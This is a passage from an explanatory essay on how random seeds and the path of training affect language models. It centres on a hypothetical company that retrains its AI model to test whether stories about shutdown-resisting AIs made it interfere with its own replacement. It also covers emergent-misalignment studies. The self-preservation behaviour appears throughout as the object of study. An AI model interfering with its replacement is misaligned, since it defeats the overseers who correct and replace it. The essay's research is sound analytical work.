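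A model and its twin differed in the whole row, whereas the models with different passages differed only in the 194 tokens. If Speck and Shepard had compared each model with its twin, they would have found a clear but misleading difference at the end of training. The largest such difference, 0.052 nats, was on a passage the model had never seen. They attribute it to a drift shared by all the models with a replaced row.

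While the effect on the passages faded, the weights of the model and its twin kept moving apart. Fifty steps after the replacement, the distance between them was less than 1% of the typical distance between two models with different seeds. By the end of training it was 44.1%, with most of the increase occurring by the midpoint. This percentage is probably too low, because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, which exaggerates the distance between models with different seeds.

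A second measure, the loss barrier, gave a much smaller difference. Blending two models by taking a weighted average of their weights usually produces a model that predicts text worse than either original. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two originals' losses. It averaged 0.148 between a model and its twin, which is 3.0% of the 4.93 average between models with different seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the replacement moved the model within its basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, but not into another basin.

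The passage's content made little difference. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did, and the barriers were similar. In the one comparison that Speck and Shepard preregistered, the barriers for made-up and true passages differed by 0.007, well below the 0.032 they could reliably detect.

This complicates the single-model counterfactual. If any replaced row can move the weights this far, much of the distance between an original model and its retrained version may be unrelated to what was removed. The company could remove the stories by setting their loss weights to zero or by replacing them with other documents, and the two methods would give models with different weights. The low barrier is some reassurance that matched models stay similar in ways that matter, but neither measure tests behaviour. The company could repeat its retraining at the original seed with several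 sets of replacement documents. If every version were harmless, the claim that this assistant would have been harmless without the stories would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what removing all the stories would do. One row is about 0.00004% of the training tokens in Speck and Shepard's runs, while the company's stories make up 0.016% of its data, a share nearly 400 times as large. The replaced row also appeared only once, when training was 2% complete, which left the other 98% for its effect to fade. The stories are scattered throughout training, so the assistant is trained on new ones until near the end. They also all feature an AI that fights its own shutdown, and 40,000 small updates in a shared direction could add up even if the effect of a single one fades. Speck and Shepard tested one model size and one point in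 training, and they list larger or repeated changes among the ways to make an effect easier to detect. Their models also weren't trained as assistants, so the experiment didn't measure anything like a goal.

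## How differently do models turn out when only the seed changes?

Whether another seed would have produced a similar assistant depends partly on what the company measures. Models trained identically except for the seed reach nearly the same average loss and score similarly on standard tests. They can still behave very differently on inputs unlike their training data, and an email announcing that the assistant will be replaced is probably one of them.

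### Average performance

A seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, five times with both changed, five times with only the starting weights changed, and five times with only the order changed. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 with both changed, 0.0076 with new starting weights and 0.0072 with a new order. A curve they fitted puts the loss of a model this size at about 3.6, so the loss typically varies by around 0.2% between seeds.

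If the two sources of chance simply added up, changing both would give a standard deviation of

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105,

which is more than the 0.0082 they measured. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. But earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite points the same way, since it found that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation in final loss. An experimenter who keeps the original starting weights but lets the data order shift therefore gets rid of very little of the variation.

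Scores on standard tests are also fairly stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models. It added 45 runs to the existing five, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent among models of the same size. Only two runs, both with 410 million weights, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were also the only two in which the loss suddenly spiked during training. A spike like that in the company's retrained assistant would be a reason to repeat the run before attributing any change in behaviour to the missing stories.

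Differences between seeds can still be large enough to mislead researchers. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the starting weights or the order of the data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4%. He warns that many of the small gains researchers report for new network designs at this scale come from chance.

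Some apparent differences between seeds come from the test rather than the models. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation between seeds on tests of gender bias, but attributed it to small or poorly made tests. The company's 200 scenarios have the same problem to some degree. If an assistant's true rate of interference is 30%, its measured rate will typically be off by about three percentage points, so assistants that score 28% and 33% may have the same true rate.

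### Different predictions at the same loss

Loss and accuracy are averages, and two models can have the same average while making different mistakes. van der Wal and colleagues checked for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two models give the same answer beyond what chance would produce. If p is the share of questions on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

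κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

For two seeds at the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If both models choose each of four options equally often, c is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions and give different answers to more than a third, despite having similar accuracy. These are small models, and some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing on questions they can't answer.

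Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. They measured the difference between two models' predictions p and q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)],

where the sum is over all tokens s. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. They applied this to five seeds of each Pythia size, at many points during training.

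For about the first 16 steps, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. By step 256 the models have learned how common each token is, which is the same for every seed, so their predictions converge. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they start to use context, and their predictions move sharply apart. The loss keeps falling as they diverge, so they fit the training data better even though they agree less. After step 2,000 they slowly converge again. The larger models do so faster, and the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

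By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training started. Common tokens make up most of any text, so they dominate the average loss, which can be stable even when models differ greatly on rarer material. The company's stories are a tiny share of its data, and what an assistant learns from them could easily vary with the seed, although Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

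A result on combining models also suggests that models trained with different seeds learn different things. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of three of their 300-million-weight models, each trained with a different seed. The combination had a lower loss than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data. Averaging would not have lowered the loss if the three models had made the same predictions.

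### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Models with equal test scores can behave differently. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) reported that copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, varied widely in how they generalised, even though they scored similarly on the ordinary test set. *Underspecification presents challenges for credibility in modern machine learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The seed can affect which of these models training produces, because the data and the objective don't determine it.

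Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this in an artificial world simple enough that they could pretrain 278 models on it. Its 5,175 cities are real but appear in the training text only as codes such as p_6400. The training text includes geometric facts, such as that the distance between two codes is 728, but never the cities' coordinates, so a model has to learn their relative positions to predict these facts. Each model was a small six-layer network trained for 656,000 steps, and only the starting weights and the data order differed between runs.

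They then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test mixed cities from both groups, so a model could do well only if it had placed them on a single map. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing gets 6% right, and always giving the most common angle gets 10%.

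The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park count a model as generalising only if it scores above 0.205, slightly more than the best result from models whose pretraining had never related the two groups. Of the 278 models, 216 failed to meet this threshold and only three reached 0.40. The median model scored 0.89 on held-out questions of the familiar kind, and models that failed the mixed test did as well on these as models that passed it.

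Pretraining loss predicted poorly which models would generalise. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed test was −0.41, which accounts for 17% of the variance. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30, about as many as a random choice of 27 would include. To rule out small differences in loss as the cause, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where each first reached a common loss, using half the usual budget. Accuracy still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. These results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints, so most of the difference between models was already present at the earlier checkpoints.

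### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning has its own seed, and repeating it takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. Yang and Park compared the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds by fine-tuning seven of their pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The table gives each model's accuracy on the mixed test, ordered by median accuracy.

| Pretrained model | Lowest of 14 | Median | Highest of 14 |
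|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| 6 | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |

With every fine-tuning seed, the best two models did well and the worst two did badly. Only the middle three models' results depended much on the fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance.

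That figure is too high for a typical set of models, because Yang and Park had picked the seven to cover the whole range. They repeated the test on 43 pretrained models chosen at random, with ten fine-tuning seeds each. The standard deviation between pretrained models was 0.036, and the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs of the same model was 0.021. The share due to the pretraining seed is the variance between models divided by the total,

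0.036² / (0.036² + 0.021²) ≈ 0.75,

or 73.6% before rounding.

Most experiments on emergent misalignment repeat only the fine-tuning. For example, the ten insecure-code models that Betley and colleagues pooled all began as the same GPT-4o. Such repeats show how much the results of fine-tuning vary for one pretrained model. If large models resemble those of Yang and Park, pretraining is a bigger source of variation, and a model from another pretraining run on identical data might respond to the insecure code quite differently.

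### Lucky weights or lucky order

A pretrained model might generalise well because it began with good weights or because it saw the data in a good order. To separate these two effects, Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined the starting weights from each with the data order from every other. With the ten originals, this made 100 models, each pretrained in full.

Success seems to depend on the particular pairing of starting weights and order, rather than on either alone. A seed's original score barely correlated with how its starting weights did with other orders (−0.12) or how its order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best of the original ten seeds scored about 0.41, but its starting weights averaged 0.15 with other orders, and its order averaged 0.18 with other starting weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two seeds that supplied its parts had scored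 only 0.30 and 0.25. Each pairing had only one pretraining run, so the grid is better evidence that starting weights and order interact than of how well any one pairing does.

In Yang and Park's setting, reusing the original starting weights but reshuffling the data is no better than drawing a new seed. This strengthens the case for keeping the remaining data in its original positions in the training order after a deletion.

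### Why the models differ

Yang and Park suspected that the internal map a model forms in pretraining determines what it can learn later. To test this, they used a separate version of the set-up in which they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training. Average accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they fed in other cities' coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

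They also copied a good model's map into two poor models by pushing the poor models' internal activity towards the good one's, during some extra pretraining and again during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and 0.27 in the other. Training the poor models to imitate the good one's predictions had no such effect, although afterwards they chose the same most likely token as the good one 83–84% of the time. Models can therefore produce very similar outputs and still respond differently to further training, a difference that comparing only their answers could miss.

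The pattern also appears in real language models, though it is weaker. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten seeds of Pythia at each of two sizes on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked the models which country some of these people live in, a question the models had never seen about those people. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. Each model was fine-tuned only once in this comparison, so some of the range comes from the fine-tuning seed.

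These models are small, and the main results come from a world made of a few geometric relations. Yang and Park say they don't know whether the lottery persists in pretraining at scale. They measured an ability rather than an inclination. An assistant could have the abilities it needs to interfere with its replacement and not use them, and nobody has pretrained hundreds of models to see how much the tendency to interfere varies.

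### All-or-nothing outcomes

For some abilities, models trained with different seeds fall into two groups, with hardly any in between, rather than forming a bell curve around an average.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. MMLU scores tend to jump once a model learns the answer format. The researchers continued training the models on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, so that learning the format had to compete with ordinary language modelling. They expected that near the scale at which the ability usually appears, some seeds would learn it and others wouldn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarises their finding that on many tasks, models of a given size either solve the task reliably or fail entirely, depending on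 the seed, and that the share that succeed grows with size. Average scores can therefore rise smoothly with size even when the scores of individual models jump.

The 2026 paper adds that the point in a run at which an ability appears is also partly random. In ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes, abilities appeared suddenly, when a model learned the attention patterns the task requires, meaning which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one.

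If interference works like this, removing the stories may change how many seeds produce assistants that interfere at all, rather than make every assistant a little less likely to interfere. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 assistants trained with the stories were harmless, compared with 80 of every 100 trained without them. With a new seed, a harmless assistant would be the most likely result either way, so getting one would be weak evidence about the stories' effect.

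There is less evidence on goal-like behaviour, but it suggests that seeds matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion weights, using several seeds and collecting more than a million responses. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The other ten open models may include some that no seed misaligned as well as some whose seeds disagreed, so the count doesn't measure seed variance. It does show that a single fine-tuning run, whether misaligned or not, is weak evidence of how a model responds to a dataset.

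### What path dependence is

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the course of training, not only on the data and the objective. That course includes both the random choices and the developer's choices, such as which data come first and how the learning rate changes.

In their 2022 essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger described two extremes of path dependence. If it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. One could then predict the result by asking which solution training favours among those that fit the data, perhaps because it is the simplest. If path dependence is high, different runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the order in which a model learns things.

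Suppose that early in pretraining the assistant learns from the stories to expect AIs to resist being switched off, and that little in the later data contradicts this. If path dependence is high, the expectation could survive even if the later data would never have produced it. If path dependence is low, enough further training on data without the stories would produce the same assistant as if it had never been trained on them.

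### When a run becomes committed

*Linear mode connectivity and the lottery ticket hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2020) introduced a test for whether the rest of a training run can still lead to different basins, or regions of low loss. An experimenter trains a network up to some step, makes two copies, finishes training each with the data in a different order, and then blends the weights of the two finished networks. If the blends perform as well as the finished networks, there is no loss barrier between them, and the basin was already determined when the copies were made. If the blends perform worse, the original run could still have ended in different basins. The paper found that image classifiers started passing this test early in training.

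Language models behave in a broadly similar way. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately pretrained models, the averaged model did little better than guessing on standard tests. When they instead continued pretraining one model in several separate runs and averaged the resulting weights, the averaged model slightly outperformed combining the separate models' outputs. They tentatively suggest that pretraining from scratch takes each model into a different basin, while continued training stays in the one it started from. Speck and Shepard's twins, which were identical for the first 200 steps, also ended with only a small barrier between them.

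Two models can be in the same basin and still behave differently, because the test measures only average loss. Yang and Park's models show how much else can vary when average loss stays the same. A barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently either, because it can arise merely from their internal units being in a different order. If the company wants to know when its assistant became committed to interfering, it should both blend the copies' weights and compare how often the copies interfere.

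### Two results that suggest less path dependence

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a way to fine-tune a model on harmful data without causing emergent misalignment. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. In some runs the learning rate fell smoothly, in some it fell and then restarted, and in others it rose and fell repeatedly. Misalignment usually grew as the model fitted the harmful data better, so a model could look better aligned just because it had learned the data less well. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

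They found no large differences of this kind. The biggest gap shrank steadily as they scored more responses, as it would if it were mostly sampling noise. For this model and dataset, changing the schedule didn't produce a better-aligned model that had learned the advice equally well.

This is some evidence of low path dependence, but only for one fine-tuning task and one kind of change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all misaligned. They also started every run from the same model, so anything pretraining had already fixed was the same in all of them.

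Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, examined the other end of training. They trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes, from a tenth of a standard deviation to 2.5, and asked whether the starting size still affected the finished network. If σ is the size of the starting weights, s the seed and m the test accuracy, their measure of memory is

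max over σ of E[m(σ, s)] − min over σ of E[m(σ, s)],

where E is the average over seeds. A value of zero means that the average accuracy no longer depends on σ.

How much the size of the starting weights affected test accuracy depended on the training method. The effect was large with plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, when the learning rate was low. With batches of 128 images, test accuracy was 85.0% from the smallest starting weights and 58.6% from the largest, although all of the networks had learned the training images almost perfectly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes over the data) barely changed the gap. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, which rescale each update, the gap was between 4.0 and 4.7 percentage points. A well-tuned version of plain gradient descent, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and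 altered copies of the training images, eliminated it.

The effect of a network's starting weights therefore disappears in some cases and persists in others, and longer training doesn't guarantee that it will disappear. A training method can also erase the effect of how large the starting weights were without erasing the effect of their particular values. Starting weights may therefore still matter for language models, which are mostly trained with methods like AdamW. Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights and averaged over the seeds, so two networks with the same average accuracy could still have learned different things. Yang and Park also trained with AdamW, and their models differed sevenfold on the mixed test.

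### Seed variance without path dependence, and the reverse

Seed variance and path dependence often go together, since a small random difference early in training can affect the final model only if later training preserves or amplifies it. But a training procedure can have one without much of the other.

If the learning rate stays high until the last step, the weights keep fluctuating and the final model depends on which examples came last. Measurements would then vary from seed to seed even if the early part of training had no lasting effect. Averaging the weights over the last stretch of the run would remove much of this variation, but not any differences that were fixed at the start of training.

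The outcome can also depend heavily on the training path when it barely varies across seeds, and this case is easier to overlook. Suppose every run has the stories at the beginning of training and ordinary office documents at the end, and every run produces an assistant that interferes about 30% of the time. The seed variance is close to zero. Yet if the company moved the stories to the end, every assistant might interfere 60% of the time. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal this, because every run would still have the stories at the beginning.

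Yang and Park's artificial world contains a possible example. They pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then trained them on the missing relations, and finally fine-tuned them on the angle task. In 25 fine-tuning runs, accuracy on the mixed test stayed between 0.06 and 0.19. Of the 278 models that had seen both kinds of relation from the start, 62 scored above 0.205. Training on the missing relations made the two maps less sharply separated, but it came too late to merge them.

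The scores alone are weaker evidence than the 25 runs suggest, because those runs came from only five pretrained models. Since 78% of the ordinary models also failed, five of them picked at random would all fail about 29% of the time (0.78 to the fifth power). The separate maps inside the networks are better evidence that the late data did not have the same effect as early data.

### Removing the stories early or late

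If training is strongly path dependent, a late removal, like those Rosser and Lee tried, would be less effective than a removal from the start, even if most of the stories came late. The company could measure the difference using checkpoints saved during the original run. From each of several checkpoints, it would finish training once with the remaining stories and once without them, keeping everything else in the same order. Suppose removing the stories from the start reduces interference from 30% to 1%, removing them from a tenth of the way through reduces it to 8%, and removing them from halfway reduces it only to 28%. The stories would then have had most of their effect in the first half of pretraining, even though half of them came later.

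The company could help separate the effect of the stories from chance by training a few more copies from the same checkpoints, with all the remaining stories in place but the data in a new order each time. If the copies made a tenth of the way through interfere anywhere from 5% to 60% of the time, the assistant's behaviour was not yet settled at that point, and the fall to 8% might be due as much to luck as to the missing stories. If the copies made at halfway all stay between 27% and 33%, a new order no longer makes much difference by then. New data might still change the assistant, because reordering documents is a milder disturbance than removing thousands that all push in the same direction. The run that drops the stories at halfway directly tests whether removing them does so.

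## How many retrained models are needed, and how is the result stated?

If different seeds can produce different assistants, one retrained assistant can't show how assistants trained without the stories usually behave. The company needs a group of runs without the stories and another group with them for comparison, with a different seed for each run in a group. Climate scientists, who repeat their simulations for the same reason, call such a group an ensemble. The company needs new runs with the stories even though it already has an assistant trained on the full data, because one assistant can't represent a group, and this one is a particularly poor choice.

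### Why the original assistant doesn't count

The company is investigating its assistant only because the assistant interfered with its own replacement. The assistant is therefore not a random draw from those that training on the full data can produce, and it may be an unusually bad one.

As before, an assistant is a resister if it interferes in more than 10% of the scenarios. Suppose that 30% of seeds produce resisters whether or not the stories are in the data. If the company retrains once without the stories, using a new seed, it has a 70% chance of getting a harmless assistant and wrongly blaming the stories.

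New runs on the full data solve the problem, as long as the company leaves the original assistant out of the count. If it trained nine new assistants and counted the original as the tenth, it would expect 3.7 resisters (the original plus 30% of nine) instead of the 3 expected from ten new assistants, and the stories would look more harmful than they are.

### Comparing two probabilities

Let P1 be the probability that a training run with the stories produces a resister, and P0 the probability that a run without them does. Both are shares of seeds, whereas m is the share of scenarios in which one assistant interferes. The runs that keep the stories should be random-removal controls, as before.

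Suppose the company trains ten assistants with the stories and ten without, each with a different seed. Eight of those trained with the stories are resisters, and two of those trained without them are, so the company estimates P1 = 0.8 and P0 = 0.2. It can compare these estimates in three ways.

| Measure | Formula | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | P1 − P0 | 0.6 |
| Risk ratio | P1 / P0 | 4 |
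| Fraction of attributable risk | 1 − P0 / P1 | 0.75 |

The risk difference is the most useful measure for deciding what to do about the next model. Here, removing the stories would lead to about 60 fewer resisters per 100 runs. If P1 were 4% and P0 were 1%, the risk ratio would still be 4 and the attributable fraction 0.75, but removing the stories would lead to only three fewer. So the company should report P1 and P0 alongside any ratio.

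An attributable fraction of 0.75 means that the probability of getting a resister is 75% lower without the stories. It doesn't mean that the stories produced three quarters of the original assistant's interference, although the name can suggest this.

All three measures depend on the definition of a resister. Suppose the ten assistants trained with the stories interfered in 2, 6, 12, 14, 18, 23, 27, 31, 38 and 44% of the scenarios, and the ten trained without them interfered in 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 13 and 33%.

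| An assistant is a resister if it interferes in | With the stories | Without the stories | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 5% of scenarios | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| more than 10% | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| at least 30% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 | 0.67 |

The company should fix the cut-off before seeing these scores, because otherwise it could pick the one that made the stories look worst. It should also report the averages, which don't need a cut-off. Interference averages 21.5% with the stories and 7% without them, a difference of 14.5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 26. The company should publish every assistant's score too, because removing data can change how much assistants differ from one another without changing their average.

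### The same comparison in climate science

Climate scientists borrowed the attributable fraction from epidemiology to study whether human emissions contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) credits the approach to the physicist Myles Allen and his colleagues, beginning with Allen's *Liability for climate change* (2003). Allen was interested in whether people could sue over climate damage. The New Statesman gives an example of his argument in which past emissions have made a flood ten times as likely, so 90% of the damage is attributable to them. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) uses the same formula, where P1 is the probability of an event with human influence on the climate and P0 is the probability without that influence.

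Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied this to the summer of 2003, when the average temperature over much of Europe passed a level not reached in any other year since records began in 1851. They compared simulations of the climate with and without human influence, and concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives their risk ratio as 4 (range 2 to 10) and their attributable fraction as 75% (range 50 to 90%). The central values happen to match the company's.

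The heatwave could still have happened without human influence, so Stott and colleagues call it "an ill-posed question" whether human influence caused it in a simple deterministic sense (reproduced in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave*, 2004). The company faces the same problem if some assistants resist replacement even when trained without the stories.

*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes how the World Weather Attribution group uses the observed event as a threshold and estimates how likely an event at least that severe is with and without human emissions. The equivalent for the company would be to count the assistants that interfere in at least 30% of the scenarios, the rate at which the original interfered.

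Philip and colleagues also warn that a collection of attribution studies is biased towards events that climate change has made more likely, because events it has made rarer happen less often and so are studied less. Retraining experiments probably have a similar bias. Developers investigate behaviours that appear, so they are more likely to notice data that cause a bad behaviour than data that prevent one.

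Another of their warnings applies to reusing the original seed. Some climate researchers fix their simulations to the exact weather conditions in which an extreme event occurred. Those conditions were close to ideal for the event, so almost any change to the simulation, whether warming or cooling, can make it less likely. Philip and colleagues advise simulating a warmer climate as well. If the event is less likely in both the cooler and the warmer climate than in the present one, the choice of conditions may be responsible.

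The original assistant's seed may also have been close to ideal for producing a resister. If so, removing the stories could make the assistant harmless just by disturbing the run. The company could test this by retraining with the original seed and extra stories. If adding stories reduced the interference as much as removing them did, the seed would be a better explanation than the stories. The earlier random-removal control still interfered in 29% of the scenarios, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it tested only one disturbance.

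### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Hannart and colleagues note that nobody can observe a sample of Earth-like climates. Climate scientists have to estimate both probabilities from simulations, which simplify the real climate and may be wrong. The company can avoid this problem by running its actual training procedure again. If it experiments on smaller models to save money, it will have to show that they respond to the stories as the full-sized assistant does.

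Climate scientists have an advantage in estimating the probability of rare events because temperature varies continuously. Hannart and colleagues put the usual size of an ensemble at 10 to 100 runs, far too few to count events that happen once in a thousand years. But researchers can fit a curve to the simulated temperatures and use its tail to estimate the probability of an extreme. For the 2003 heatwave, Hannart and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.8% a year with human influence and 0.08% without it.

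Nobody knows how rates of interference are distributed across seeds. If assistants fall into two groups, as models do for some abilities, a curve fitted to the harmless ones would be little help in estimating how often the others occur. To estimate the probability of a rare kind of assistant, the company would probably have to train enough assistants to find some.

### What a small number of runs can show

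Suppose the true values are 0.8 for P1 and 0.2 for P0. If the company trained one assistant of each kind, with independent seeds, only the one trained with the stories would be a resister 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Both would be resisters or both would be harmless 32% of the time, and only the one trained without the stories would be a resister 4% of the time. So even with an effect this large, a single pair of runs would fail to show it 36% of the time.

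Ten runs in each group give much better evidence. If the stories made no difference, chance would divide the ten resisters at least as unevenly as 8 and 2 about 2.3% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.023), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The size of the effect remains very uncertain. A common way to calculate a confidence interval for a risk ratio is to work with its logarithm. If a of n₁ runs with the stories and b of n₀ runs without them produce resisters, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

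√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀) = √(1/8 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10) = 0.65.

The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 14 for the risk ratio, or an attributable fraction between 0.10 and 0.93. The approximation is rough with so few runs, but it shows that the company knows little about the size of the effect, since the data are compatible with the stories accounting for anywhere from about a tenth of the risk to nearly all of it.

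The company was also fairly lucky to get a clear result. If the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, an experiment with ten runs in each group gives a p-value below 0.05 in only about 64% of cases (the match with the earlier 64% is a coincidence). Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. The company would need between 80 and 90 runs in each group, depending on the test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 20%. Each model in Tice and colleagues' experiment took 20,000 H100 hours. At that rate, two groups of ten would take 400,000 hours, and two groups of 80 would take 3.2 million.

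Even if none of the ten assistants trained without the stories is a resister, ten are too few to show that P0 is close to zero. The estimated P0 would be zero, the attributable fraction would be 1 and the risk ratio would be undefined. But the two-sided 95% interval for P0 would run from zero to about 31%, because with a P0 of 31% there would still be a 2.5% chance of finding no resisters among ten assistants (0.69 to the tenth power is about 0.025). To bring the upper end of the interval below 5%, the company would have to train 72 assistants without finding a resister.

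### More test scenarios or more runs

Testing an assistant takes much less compute than training one, so the company might hope to make up for a shortage of runs with more scenarios. This works only up to a point. If σ is the standard deviation of the true rate of interference between runs, p the average rate, k the number of scenarios and n the number of runs, the standard error of the group's average is about

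√[(σ² + p(1 − p)/k) / n].

Adding scenarios shrinks only the term containing k. Suppose the assistants' true rates vary by 10 percentage points around an average of 30%.

| Runs | Scenarios per run | Total tests | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 1.9 |

With three runs, even unlimited scenarios would leave the standard error at 5.8 points (10 divided by the square root of 3). The difference between two groups of three runs would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a fall of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

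If the company pretrains one model without the stories and fine-tunes it with ten seeds, it gets ten assistants but only one sample of how pretraining varies. Given the spreads that Yang and Park found in their random sample of small models, the average accuracy of ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model has a standard error of 0.037. With ten separately pretrained models, each fine-tuned once, the standard error is 0.013.

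Researchers often use a single seed anyway. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, cite a survey of 85 papers on language processing, 24 of which used one fixed seed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds on some tasks but varied by more than ten percentage points on others, and they warn against relying on single-seed evaluations.

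Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which presents EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, using one seed for each of the 104 combinations. EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. A model's score is the rise in these behaviours after fine-tuning, as a fraction of the largest possible rise, averaged over behaviours and datasets.

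To calculate confidence intervals, Domingues and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test items and recomputed the scores. The intervals are narrow: Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 0.220, with an interval of 0.213 to 0.225. The next model up, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.236, and the two intervals don't overlap. But the intervals reflect only the choice of test items and, as Domingues and colleagues say, leave out variation between training seeds. With other seeds, the order of the two models might reverse. Averaging over 13 datasets should cancel some of this variation, but nobody can tell how much without repeating the runs. Domingues and colleagues say that using several seeds for every combination would have required substantially more computing.

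Most of their harmful datasets also have a harmless counterpart with the same prompts, and they fine-tuned a model on each with the same seed. They argue that a difference between the two models therefore can't come from training randomness. This claim is too strong, because although sharing a seed gives both runs the same random choices, the difference might be larger or smaller with another shared seed.

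### Did the stories make this assistant a resister?

P1 and P0 describe groups of assistants, but the company may also have to explain the behavior of the one that interfered. In *Probabilities of causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that a resister trained with the stories would have been harmless if trained without them.

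As the earlier example of 100 seeds showed, separate groups of runs don't determine this probability, but they do limit it. If the cause is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, as it is when the company decides which runs include the stories, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

max(0, P1 − P0) / P1 ≤ PN ≤ min(P1, 1 − P0) / P1.

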